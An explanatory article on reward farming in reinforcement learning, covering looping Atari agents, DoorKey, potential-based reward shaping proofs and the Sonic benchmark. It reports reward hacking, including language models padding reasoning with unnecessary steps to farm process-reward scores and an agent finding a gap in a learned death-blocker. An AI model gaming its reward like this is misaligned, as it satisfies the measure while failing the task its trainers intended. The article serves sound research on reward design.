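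*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that learned to wait for enemies in the Atari game Alien. It picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived. It could not tell when the invincibility ended, which limited how long this could work. The researchers attribute the behavior partly to rewarding the raw number of points instead of counting every gain as 1, which made the agent focus more on high-value enemies and sometimes neglect the main objective. After the full training time, the average scores of their three Alien agents ranged from 4,581 to 5,879, but the paper doesn't identify which of them waited for enemies.

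### Replay through death

In some games, losing a life resets part of the level and makes its points available again, so an agent can learn to die on purpose to collect them repeatedly.

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. If the bird dies at the right moment on level 1, it has to repeat part of the level and can collect the points there again. Saunders and colleagues explain that the agent earns more this way than it can on level 2 at its current level of skill, because level 2 takes a long time to master. They believe a person would never get stuck in this loop.

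Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent the deaths without changing the reward for playing. A program trained on human decisions blocked actions that would kill the bird on level 1, and the agent received a penalty for attempting them. In an early version of the experiment, this worked for the first 16 million frames, but deaths then rose almost to the level of an agent without blocking. The agent had found a spot in the top right corner where it could wait for the coyote and the program failed to detect the danger. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the program's training data, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. Some deaths continued because the reward still favoured dying, so the agent could gain from any gap in the blocking.

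In the Q*bert loop, the agent also regains the life it loses. In this Atari game, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and must change the colour of every one to complete the level. The agent trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn an extra one, so it could repeat this.

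Chrabaszcz and colleagues found this loop with an evolution strategy, a method that does not assign credit to individual actions. In each round, the method made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, played one game with each, and combined the 50 best into the network for the next round, giving more weight to those that scored higher. It ranked the copies only by their total undiscounted score, and a game could last up to 25,000 steps. The researchers let each game continue after the agent lost a life so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. If they had ended the game at the first death, jumping off the edge would have earned only the points for one enemy.

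The same method found a second exploit in Q*bert, so the scores for that game need careful reading. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers did not understand, the game did not advance to the next level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to 1 million points before time ran out. The exploit worked in only 8 of 30 test games, and the other 22 ended with low scores.

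The three agents trained for the full time had average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The paper does not match these scores to the two exploits, but 8 games at nearly 1 million points would be enough to bring a 30-game average to a little over 260,000, so the highest score almost certainly comes from the bug. The paper gives no separate score for the death loop. Chrabaszcz and colleagues presented both exploits as interesting solutions and did not try to remove them.

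### Loops that need no new supply

In some recent examples, agents can farm points without needing anything in the game to reappear or recover. An agent can undo its own action and repeat it, or a faulty reward function can reward the same behaviour indefinitely.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) reports reward farming in DoorKey, a small grid puzzle where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The reward was homeostatic, meaning it imitated how a body keeps its internal state within limits. Some agents earned reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping an object. In recorded episodes, these agents averaged 137 to 184 pick-up attempts, although solving the puzzle takes only one key.

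Unlike most studies in this literature, this one counted how many training runs ended in farming. The number depended on a reward setting the paper calls growth. Farming occurred in 0 of 20 runs with growth at 1/160, 4 of 20 at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The difference between 1/60 and 1/40 could be due to chance (p = 0.088), but the difference between 1/40 and 1/30 is unlikely to be (p = 0.003). Because the puzzle and the learning method stayed the same, these results show that changing the reward alone can make farming more common. The paper also concludes that farming was not the best policy under this reward. The agents had settled during training on a local optimum like the one in Jueng's grid.

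In Private Eye, an Atari detective game, an agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. It came from the same 2018 experiments as the agent that stayed at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. The game gave no points for walking back and forth, but the reward function learned from human feedback rewarded it. Sometimes the agent jumped and missed, which suggests to Marklund and colleagues that the function rewarded almost catching the suspect. Agents have also looped for other rewards that did not come from a game's score. For example, one rode a bicycle in circles, and another watched flowers in Pokémon.

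The table compares the main cases. They show that agents farm points in many kinds of games, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because researchers tend to write about the loops that surprise them.

| Case | Reward | What keeps the points coming | What the researchers measured | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Game score | Targets reappear | Average score 20% above human players | Suggested remedies |
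| Cheese Cat-Astrophe, Blades of Vengeance | Game score | Unknown | Nothing reported beyond the clips | No reported fix |
| StarCraft II | Damage, kills and wins | Shields recharge | Return rose while the win rate fell | Reported a patch, but later papers still describe the problem |
| NetHack | Game score, ranked by median | New monsters arrive | Winner's median score of 5,300; some entries kept to the first level | Added measures of progress |
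| Alien | Game score | New enemies arrive | Scores not matched to the behaviour | No reported fix |
| Road Runner | Game score | Death restarts part of level 1 | Deaths rose again after 16 million frames | Blocked deaths, with partial success |
| Q*bert | Game score | Each kill pays for the lost life | No separate score for the loop | No reported fix |
| DoorKey | Homeostatic reward | The agent drops the object | 0 to 18 of 20 runs farmed, depending on the reward setting | Compared reward settings |

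## Loops created by added rewards, and the condition that rules them out

The StarCraft agents that waited for shields to recharge were farming a shaping reward. Shaping rewards are easier to fix than a game's score because the designer chooses their form, and one form never changes which policy is best.

### The bicycle and the football robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A beginner is unlikely to reach a distant goal by accident, so they also rewarded the agent for riding towards it. In their first experiments, they did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward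 transformations*.

The bicycle earns reward while it heads towards the goal, for about half of each circle, and receives no penalty while it heads away. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained and the goal were far away, one lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius would earn the reward for 100 metres of progress, although the bicycle would end up where it began.

According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which credits the story to a 1999 paper, a football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned a much smaller loop, standing next to the ball and vibrating rapidly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a hypothetical version in which an agent rewarded for contact might switch between touching the ball and not touching it instead of trying to win. The bicycle case is better documented because the people who trained the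 agent described both the circling and the reward that caused it.

### A ring of four states

In a small example of this fault, four states, A, B, C and D, form a ring. The agent starts at A and can move from A to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. From D, it can also move to the goal, which earns 100 points and ends the episode. Every other move loses 1 point. The numbers come from Klassen's slides, where the states form a line instead of a ring.

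To help the agent find the goal, a designer adds 3 points for each of the three forward moves. The move from D back to A earns nothing extra. The agent used to lose 4 points per lap, but now it gains 5.

Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can circle any number of times before it finishes, and each lap adds 5 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal gives a discounted return of about 103 points, while circling forever gives about 126, so the best policy is never to finish.

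To remove the loop, the designer can give each state a number and add to the reward the new state's number minus the old one's. With 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 9 for D, each forward move still earns 3 extra points, but the move back to A now loses 9.

| Move | Step cost | Bonus for forward moves only | Difference between the states' numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
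| C to D | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| D to A | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| Whole lap | −4 | +9 | 0 |
| Lap including step costs | | +5 | −4 |

The agent receives the same encouragement on the way to the goal as before, but it again loses 4 points per lap. The same fix works in Klassen's version, where the agent can step back along the line. With the forward bonus, the agent earns a total of 1 point by stepping forward and then back. With differences, it loses 2 points, which is just the penalty for taking two steps.

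### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The calculation for the ring used γ = 1. Φ is like the height of the ground, and F is the discounted change in height. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they descended.

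The proof that F leaves the best policy unchanged is short. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Its added rewards, each weighted for its delay, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. A sum that collapses in this way is called a telescoping sum, and all that remains of it is

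γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If play goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits. If the episode ends, the designer removes the term by setting Φ to zero in the final state. In both cases, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does after the start. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

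On the ring with γ = 0.99, for example, the three forward moves earn 2.97, 2.94 and 2.91 extra points, and the move to the goal loses 9. Discounted for delay, these four amounts sum to exactly zero, which is −Φ(A).

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) points out that the intermediate terms in the sum cancel along every possible path. The result therefore also covers agents that see only part of the state, as most game-playing agents do.

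Roy (2024) writes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this form of reward eliminates the risk of reward cycles, which is true only of cycles that the added reward would have created. The theorem preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if the designer didn't want that policy. If circling the lagoon in the boat race is already worth more than finishing, it is still worth more after the designer adds F.

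### Why other forms are not safe in general

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also safe, but that adds no guidance.)

A bonus without the required form can still be harmless in a particular game. For example, if the designer of the ring had paid 1 point for each forward move instead of 3, a lap would still lose 1 point, so the agent should still go to the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task. A designer who knows a game's rules and rewards well can therefore use other bonuses safely, but using F safely doesn't require this knowledge.

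*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) considers a designer who knows that some moves are impossible, for example because a wall is in the way, but not how likely the remaining moves are or what they earn. It proves that F is still the only safe form for this designer, provided that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions can lead to them. The 1-point bonus on the ring fits this result because it is safe only when each step happens to carry a 1-point penalty. Without that penalty, every lap would earn 3 points.

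Jenner and colleagues call the safe rewards *conservative*, meaning that their discounted total is the same along any two endless paths from the same starting state. The term comes from physics. Gravity is a conservative force because the energy needed to lift a box to the top of a hill depends on the hill's height and not on the route. Jenner and colleagues prove that the conservative rewards are exactly those of the form F for some Φ that stays within fixed limits. For paths that stop, the total depends only on the start, the end and the number of steps. The number of steps matters because discounting makes later rewards smaller.

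Without discounting, a simple test for added rewards is to sum them around every loop. If every loop sums to zero and the agent can always get back to where it started, the added reward for each move equals the change in some potential. One such potential is zero in the starting state and, in every other state, equals the total added reward along any route from the start. Any two routes to the same state give the same total, because adding the same return path to each makes a loop that sums to zero. If a loop has a positive sum, an agent can farm it unless the game's own penalties outweigh the gain.

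A large game has too many loops to list, but it is often enough to check the reward's formula to see whether the agent loses what it gained when the game undoes the change. StarCraft's default reward fails this test because the agents lose nothing when an enemy's shields recharge. If they lost a point for every point of shield that recovered, the rewards around the loop would sum to zero.

The designer also has to test the reward that the agent actually receives. On the ring with potentials, the four moves of a lap earn 2, 2, 2 and −10 points after step costs, for a total of −4. Many Atari agents receive only the sign of each reward. For such an agent, the moves earn 1, 1, 1 and −1, so a lap is worth 2 points again, which restores the loop that the designer removed.

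### What a one-sided bonus pays

The bicycle's reward was one-sided: it paid for progress and ignored retreat. Khabibullaev and Dandekar work out what such a bonus is worth when it pays any increase in Φ and charges nothing for a decrease. Around a closed loop, Φ rises by as much in total as it falls. The bonus pays for the rises only, which are half of all the movement up and down:

½ × (sum of |Φ(s′) − Φ(s)| over the loop)

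On the ring, this is half of 3 + 3 + 3 + 9, or 9 points. The amount is positive for every loop on which Φ changes, so a one-sided bonus rewards almost any path that returns to its start. An agent that repeats a loop of L steps forever can earn at most this amount divided by 1 − γᴸ, which it reaches if the whole bonus comes at the start of each lap.

A one-sided bonus was tested in two mazes on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one within 324 steps, through a single gap in a wall or in a line of lava. It saw only the squares near it, and it earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal. Φ was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal.

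The smallest loop in these mazes takes six actions: step to the next square, turn round, step back and turn round again. Each lap gives a reward of up to 0.118, so repeating the loop forever with γ = 0.99 gives a discounted total of up to about 2.0. Going to the goal earns at most 1 point for the task and about 1 more in bonuses along the way, so the loop can match it or do slightly better.

Agents trained with the one-sided bonus learned neither maze in any of the 20 training runs. At the end of training, they revisited squares in more than 99% of test episodes. Agents trained without any added reward reached the goal in the wall maze in nearly every final test, so the bonus prevented agents from learning a task they could learn without it. When the added reward used the same distances in the form F, agents succeeded in 97% of final tests in the wall maze.

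In each episode that ran out of time, the agent collected 11.0 to 11.5 points from the one-sided bonus. The two-square loop could have earned it only about 6.4 points in 324 steps. The agents had probably learned to run back and forth over longer stretches, where they used a smaller share of their steps for turning.

A designer can make the penalty for retreating equal to the reward for advancing, as F does, or reward the agent only for covering new ground, as the maximum-distance reward does.

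### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Language models have farmed a similar reward by adding steps to their reasoning. Researchers sometimes train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution. If the language model's total reward is the sum of these scores, a longer solution can earn more than a shorter one that is just as good.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems, could collect high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Training with some of the reward models they tested gave worse results than rewarding correct final answers alone. One of their fixes, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. When these rewards are added up, all but one of the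 scores cancel, so padding a solution no longer accumulates reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, Delta can still affect which solution is best, because of the one score that remains.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) value each step by the lowest score from that point to the end of the solution, instead of summing the scores. Adding a trivial step can lower this minimum but never raise it. In their experiments, training with summed scores collapsed almost at once. Models trained with the minimum needed only about 30% as many training steps to match models trained on checked final answers.

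### What a lap can still earn

Descriptions of potential-based shaping sometimes promise too much. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, states that no cycle of states brings a net benefit from the shaping. Without discounting, this is correct, because every lap sums to zero. With discounting, the added rewards for a lap of L steps that starts and ends in s₀ come to

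(γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀)

The first factor is negative, so the lap's total is positive if Φ(s₀) is also negative. Negative potentials are common because a natural choice for Φ is minus the distance to the goal. On the ring, the designer could use −9, −6, −3 and 0 instead of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The differences between states would be the same, but with γ = 0.99 a lap from A would earn about 0.35 in added rewards.

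Even so, the agent gains nothing by circling. Its added rewards approach a total of 9 if it circles forever and come to 9 if it goes straight to the goal. Both totals equal −Φ(A), as the proof requires. As Bahrpeyma (2026) correctly states in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, individual moves around a cycle may earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

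An agent may even earn added reward for standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show this by splitting F into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first part rewards progress and is zero for an agent that doesn't move. The second is positive whenever Φ is negative, and it grows with distance from the goal. An agent that waits at A, where Φ is now −9, earns 0.09 extra points at every step. If it waited forever, these points would also add up to 9 after discounting.

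Positive potentials cause the opposite error. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a small step forward then loses reward if it raises Φ by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. Where Φ is 9 and γ is 0.99, any increase smaller than about 0.09 is penalized. With negative potentials, small steps back can earn a reward. If Φ varies continuously, some steps will always get a reward with the wrong sign. The totals are still correct, but an agent that is just beginning to learn responds to individual steps.

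### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but an agent may still fail to find it. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the future return for each action in each state. Wiewiora proves that a Q-learning agent that receives F makes the same updates as one that receives no added reward but starts with every estimate raised by the Φ of its state. With the usual ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. Shaping is therefore equivalent to choosing the agent's initial estimates, which can help or hinder its search for the best policy. The proof covers agents that store their estimates in a table, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result holds for neural networks.

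Müller and Kudenko tested how starting estimates affect learning on a 25 × 25 grid. They gave the agent what should be the ideal potential, the best return achievable from each state. When all estimates started at −1, or all at 1, the agent did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable. Starting them at 0.01 removed that delay.

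Some agents also looped even though their added reward had the safe form. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's wall maze, 3 of 10 agents with a narrower view of the maze never learned to reach the goal and circled until time ran out. Φ was based on the shortest walkable path instead of the straight-line distance. Without discounting, these agents collected 2.51 to 2.77 points in episodes that timed out and 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes that reached the goal.

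The reward for standing still seemed the most likely cause, so the researchers raised Φ by 1 everywhere except in the final states. Agents then lost points for waiting instead of earning them. Two of 10 agents still failed, compared with none of the 10 that received no added reward. The cause remains unknown. With so few runs, the difference may be partly due to chance, but the failures show that the safe form does not guarantee an agent free of loops.

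In the lava maze, agents with the wider view reached the goal in 93% of final tests with the same shortest-path potential, compared with 76% without added reward. Shaping seems to have been most useful where the agent's main difficulty was finding the gap.

The proof also assumes that Φ stays fixed. Some designers revise it during training, for example as the agent's estimates improve. Bahrpeyma explains that the sum still telescopes if each reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it reaches. Many algorithms store past moves and learn from them later. If they update only one of the two terms in a stored reward, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds.

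### The end of an episode

Müller and Kudenko describe the added reward F as a loan in which each step adds the potential Φ of the new state and the next step subtracts it. No step follows the end of an episode, so the designer has to set Φ to zero in every final state. The last step then subtracts the remaining potential without adding any.

Suppose Φ is the number of screens a character has crossed, and there is no discounting. An exit on screen 2 ends the episode and earns 10 points, while a pit on screen 20 ends it and earns nothing. If Φ keeps its value at the end, the exit is worth 12 points in total and the pit 20, so the agent gets more reward by running past the exit and jumping into the pit. If Φ is set to zero in both final states, the exit is worth 10 points and the pit nothing.

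Researchers differ on what value Φ should take when an episode reaches its time limit. Müller and Kudenko require it to be zero there too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged and accept a small error. After 324 steps with γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential, but without discounting it does not shrink, however long the episode. Φ should be zero if the learning algorithm treats a time-out as the end of the task. It should stay unchanged if the algorithm instead adds the estimate of later rewards that Pardo and colleagues recommend, because that estimate already includes the repayment.

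If Φ is set to zero at the end of an episode but is negative elsewhere, any ending, including death, raises the potential and earns a reward. Halfway through the lava maze, with the straight-line potential, a step into the lava earned about 0.5 in added reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal bring the same total added reward over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this.

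Agents with the wider view died in the lava more often early in training when they received added reward. During the first 500,000 steps, they died in 22.5% of episodes without added reward, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. These deaths only waste training time in a game where dying restarts the episode, but a robot that can break needs other protection while it learns.

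### Why the score fails the test

The score reward is also a difference, and without discounting it telescopes too, yet agents farm it. When the agent returns to A on the ring, Φ returns to 0. When the boat completes a lap of the lagoon, the boat and the targets are back where they were, but the score is 60 points higher. Both here and in OpenAI's CoastRunners example, the game restores everything the boat needs for another lap but does not reset the score that determines its reward.

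If the counter were treated as part of the game's state, a lap would not be a closed loop, because it would end in a state with a higher score. But to satisfy the theorem, Φ would have to be zero at the end of the episode, so the agent would lose its entire score on the last step. Every policy would then earn the same total from points, so the score could guide learning without affecting how policies rank.

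It is therefore worth checking whether any measure a designer wants to reward returns to its old value when the agent returns to its old situation. Position does, and so does the number of keys an agent is carrying, if dropping a key counts as a loss. Totals such as coins collected, enemies killed or damage dealt only go up, so an agent can farm them wherever the game supplies more coins or enemies.

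A potential based on position cannot replace the score if the designer follows the shaping rule exactly, because the rule is designed to add F to a reward that already defines the task. If F is the only reward, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), and the agent has no reason to prefer finishing the level to standing still. To reward progress instead of score, the designer has to omit the deduction at the end that cancels the agent's progress. Without discounting, the return is then the agent's final position minus its starting position, so the agent can increase it by getting further through the level but not by running in circles.

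## Rewarding change in position, and why agents stop at obstacles

In the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog, the player runs and jumps through levels whose exits mostly lie far to the right of the start. The console keeps Sonic's horizontal position in memory, so a scenario file can reward it directly. If xₜ is the position after t steps, the *position-change reward* for the next step is

rₜ₊₁ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ

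It is positive when Sonic moves right, negative when he moves left and zero when he stands still.

### The Sonic benchmark

Nichol and colleagues built a benchmark around this reward in 2018 to test whether practice on some levels helps an agent learn others. They took 58 levels from three games, Sonic The Hedgehog, Sonic The Hedgehog 2 and Sonic 3 & Knuckles, and set aside 11 for testing. They left out levels that were only a boss fight or did not suit the reward. Where a level ends with a boss, they put the finish line before the boss.

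Each step again lasts about a fifteenth of a second. A quarter of the time, the software holds the previous buttons for one extra frame before switching to the new ones. This makes it harder to beat a level by replaying a fixed sequence.

An episode ends when Sonic passes the horizontal position that marks the end of the level, when he loses a life, or after 4,500 steps, which is about five minutes. The reward has two parts:

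- Horizontal distance earns 9,000 points over the whole level. The software scales the points to each level's length, so halfway is worth 4,500 points on any level.
- Finishing earns a bonus that starts at 1,000 points and falls steadily to zero at step 4,500.

The game's own score plays no part. An agent that destroys the same enemy a hundred times gets nothing for it.

### Why the agent cannot farm it

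If Sonic runs 300 units to the right and back again, he earns 300 points and then loses them. Without discounting, the total reward for movement depends only on his net change in position, so any loop that ends where it began earns zero. He also cannot collect the finishing bonus repeatedly, because collecting it ends the episode.

The reward still leaves room for other exploits. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced a competition based on the benchmark, includes a short clip of an agent that had learned to slip through the walls of a level, which let it move further right and score more. The agent did not loop, but it still played the level in a way its designers had not intended.

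Discounting complicates the argument about loops, because a later loss counts for less than an equal gain earlier. Suppose Sonic takes 150 steps to run 100 units right and another 150 to run back. With γ = 0.99, the outward run adds about 52 to the discounted reward and the return run subtracts only about 11, so the loop appears to gain about 40. This is not farming, and working out what a discounted agent maximises shows why.

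### A weighted average of position

The discounted return from the position-change reward is

(x₁ − x₀) + γ(x₂ − x₁) + γ²(x₃ − x₂) + …

Each position after the first appears twice. The first bracket adds x₁ and the second subtracts γx₁, which leaves (1 − γ)x₁. In the same way, x₂ is left with a weight of γ(1 − γ), and so on. The return is therefore

Σ γᵗ(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗxₜ₊₁ − x₀

where both sums run from t = 0 onwards. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the first term on the right is a weighted average of the agent's future positions. Early positions count most. With γ = 0.99, half of the weight falls on the first 69 steps, or less than five seconds of play. With γ = 0.999, it takes 693 steps, or about 46 seconds, to reach half.

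Because an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, Sonic's return cannot exceed the furthest position he reaches minus his starting position, however often he runs back and forth. Repeating the 300-step loop forever earns a return of about 42, because he spends part of the time further to the right. Running 100 units right and staying there earns more, about 52.

The formula also covers episodes that end if we treat the agent as staying in its last position forever. Finishing is then equivalent to standing at the finish line, and dying is equivalent to standing at the place of death, so an agent that can get no further loses nothing by dying there.

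Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts, and the position-change reward is the progress part. The other part evens out the discounted totals of different routes. Without it, the agent has a reason to move right soon, but also a reason to avoid moving left, even briefly.

The same problem can arise wherever a designer rewards step-by-step improvement. Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, trains an agent to edit diagrams that summarise the shape of a dataset. She points out that the rewards for each improvement add up to the total improvement only if they are not discounted. With discounting, she recommends rewarding the final result, or adding a potential-based reward for guidance.

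### A detour that is not worth taking

Suppose Sonic stands at a wall he cannot jump over. To get past it, he has to go 100 units left to a ramp, which takes 150 steps, and then 100 units back to the right on a higher path, which takes another 150. He is now above the place where he started and can cover 200 units of new ground in 100 steps. For simplicity, assume he then stops.

| Part of the route | Steps | Change in position | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
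|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the ramp | 150 | −100 | −51.9 | −92.9 |
| Back to the wall | 150 | +100 | +11.5 | +80.0 |
| New ground | 100 | +200 | +6.2 | +141.0 |
| Whole detour | 400 | +200 | −34.2 | +128.1 |

Standing at the wall is worth 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the detour is worth about −34, so the best policy is to stand still. With γ = 0.999, the detour is worth about +128, so the agent should take it. The two choices have equal value when γ is about 0.995.

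The weighted average explains the change of sign. Sonic is to the left of the wall for the first 300 steps, which carry 95% of the weight at γ = 0.99 but only 26% at γ = 0.999.

More ground beyond the wall would hardly help. If the level went on forever and Sonic kept running at 2 units a step, the detour would still be worth about −31 at γ = 0.99. He would have to run more than four times as fast, forever, to break even. An agent with this discount factor stops at the wall because the reward it would lose in the first few seconds of the detour outweighs the discounted reward it would gain afterward.

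Heavier discounting could make finishing more attractive than looping in the boat race, but here it makes finishing less attractive because the agent has to lose reward before it can gain more. A designer who lowers γ to discourage farming may instead get an agent that stops at the first obstacle.

Language models that work on a task over many turns show a related effect. *ProCredit* (2026) studies models that earn reward for each check they pass. A turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one turn, so discounting shrinks all of those rewards. The paper calls this a length tax. Models trained with discounting used fewer turns, and their accuracy fell mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty. These models also lose reward for taking a longer route when the task may need one, though they are not moving away from a goal.

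### Labyrinth Zone

The wall and the ramp are invented, but the benchmark contains real detours of about this length. Nichol and colleagues traced a successful path through the first part of Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, a level in the original Sonic The Hedgehog. Sonic first runs right and earns reward, then has to go left and loses some of it. When he turns right again, he must first recover what he lost, so it takes some time for his total to exceed its earlier peak.

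An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 steps, to get back to the old peak after leaving it. With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps about 5% of its value if it arrives after 300 steps and about 1% if it arrives after 450. With γ = 0.999, it keeps 74% and 64%.

The invented detour takes 300 steps to return to the wall, which is at the faster end of this range. Stretching the same movements to 450 steps barely changes the value at γ = 0.99, which is about −34, and lowers the value at γ = 0.999 from 128 to about 103. The trace gives no distances, so it isn't enough to calculate the exact value of the real detour. But at γ = 0.99, almost any retreat of this length would lose more reward than it gains, unless the distance moved left were very small compared with the distance gained afterwards.

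The figure of 0.99 is realistic. Nichol and colleagues used it when they tested Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on the benchmark. They described the official reward's immediate rewards as deceptive, because agents often have to go backwards for a long time, so they trained their agents on a modified reward that did not penalize them for this. Even then, their best algorithm averaged less than a third of the available points on the test levels.

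### Why the finishing bonus hardly matters

The bonus of up to 1,000 points gives an agent that discounts future rewards little reason to accept a temporary loss. Suppose an agent runs through a level at an even pace and finishes after 1,500 steps, or 100 seconds. It earns 9,000 points for distance and a bonus of 667.

| Discount factor | Distance reward, valued at the start | Finishing bonus, valued at the start |
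|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 667 |
| 0.999 | 4,662 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 0.0002 |

At γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth about 0.0002 points when the level begins and about 148 points when the finish is ten seconds away. But by then the agent has passed nearly every obstacle and has little time left to save. Nichol and colleagues note in a footnote that discounting may prevent agents from making use of a bonus at the end of an episode.

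The bonus was meant to encourage speed, which discounting already does. An agent that reaches the right side of the level sooner has a higher weighted average of position, with or without a bonus. Making the bonus ten times larger would raise its value at the start to 0.002 points, which still would not be enough to make an agent at a wall turn back.

### The detour the agent never finds

Raising the discount factor to 0.999 makes the detour the better choice in the example, but the agent still has to discover it. By the time Sonic reaches the wall, the agent has learned to run right, because that has earned reward everywhere so far. To learn that the ramp is useful, the agent must go left for 150 steps, against that habit and while losing reward, and then climb and run right without falling. Occasional random button presses are very unlikely to produce this sequence.

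Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) write in *First return then explore* that simple, intuitive rewards commonly fail by giving sparse or deceptive feedback. They argue that avoiding both problems requires exploring the environment thoroughly.

Experiments with a simulated walking robot separate this problem from discounting. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) placed a trap in the robot's path. When trained with a standard evolution strategy, which follows only reward, the robot walked into the trap and stayed there in every run. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) used a similar trap, a U-shaped wall with its open side towards the robot. The reward was mainly the robot's speed in one direction, minus a penalty for effort. Speed in one direction adds up over time to change in position, so this is nearly the reward used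 for Sonic.

The 2020 experiment scored each attempt by its total reward over up to 1,000 steps. A robot that got stuck at the wall earned roughly 3,000 points, and one that got round it earned more, so the total reward favoured the detour. Yet undirected exploration, which relies on random variation, left the robot stuck. The methods that got round the wall and scored well deliberately searched for new places as well as pursuing reward.

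Khabibullaev and Dandekar found the same difficulty in their lava maze. Without any added reward, the agent receives no immediate penalty for moving away from the goal, yet in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time, it had never crossed the line of lava. Late in training, it seldom died there, and it failed to cross because it had not found the gap.

A misleading measure of distance made the search harder for their shaped agents. With potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal, 23% of all episodes timed out on the near side of the lava, compared with 6% when the potentials used the shortest walkable path. Although both rewards had the safe potential-based form, the straight-line version rewarded steps towards a place where the agent could not cross.

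Both causes may be present when an agent stops at a wall in a game. Comparing returns, which can expose a farming loop, can also help tell the two causes apart. Here the comparison is between a recording of a person passing the wall and standing still, using the agent's own discount factor. If the recorded path has the lower return, an agent that finds the detour should learn to avoid it. If it has the higher return, the agent probably hasn't found the detour or can't yet carry it out.

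OpenAI released recordings of people completing the Sonic levels and suggested starting training episodes from random points in them. An agent that starts on the ramp or beyond the wall can learn what to do there without first having to find its way there. This doesn't fix undervaluation, because at γ = 0.99 an agent that has mastered the rest of the level would still get a lower discounted return by going back to the ramp.

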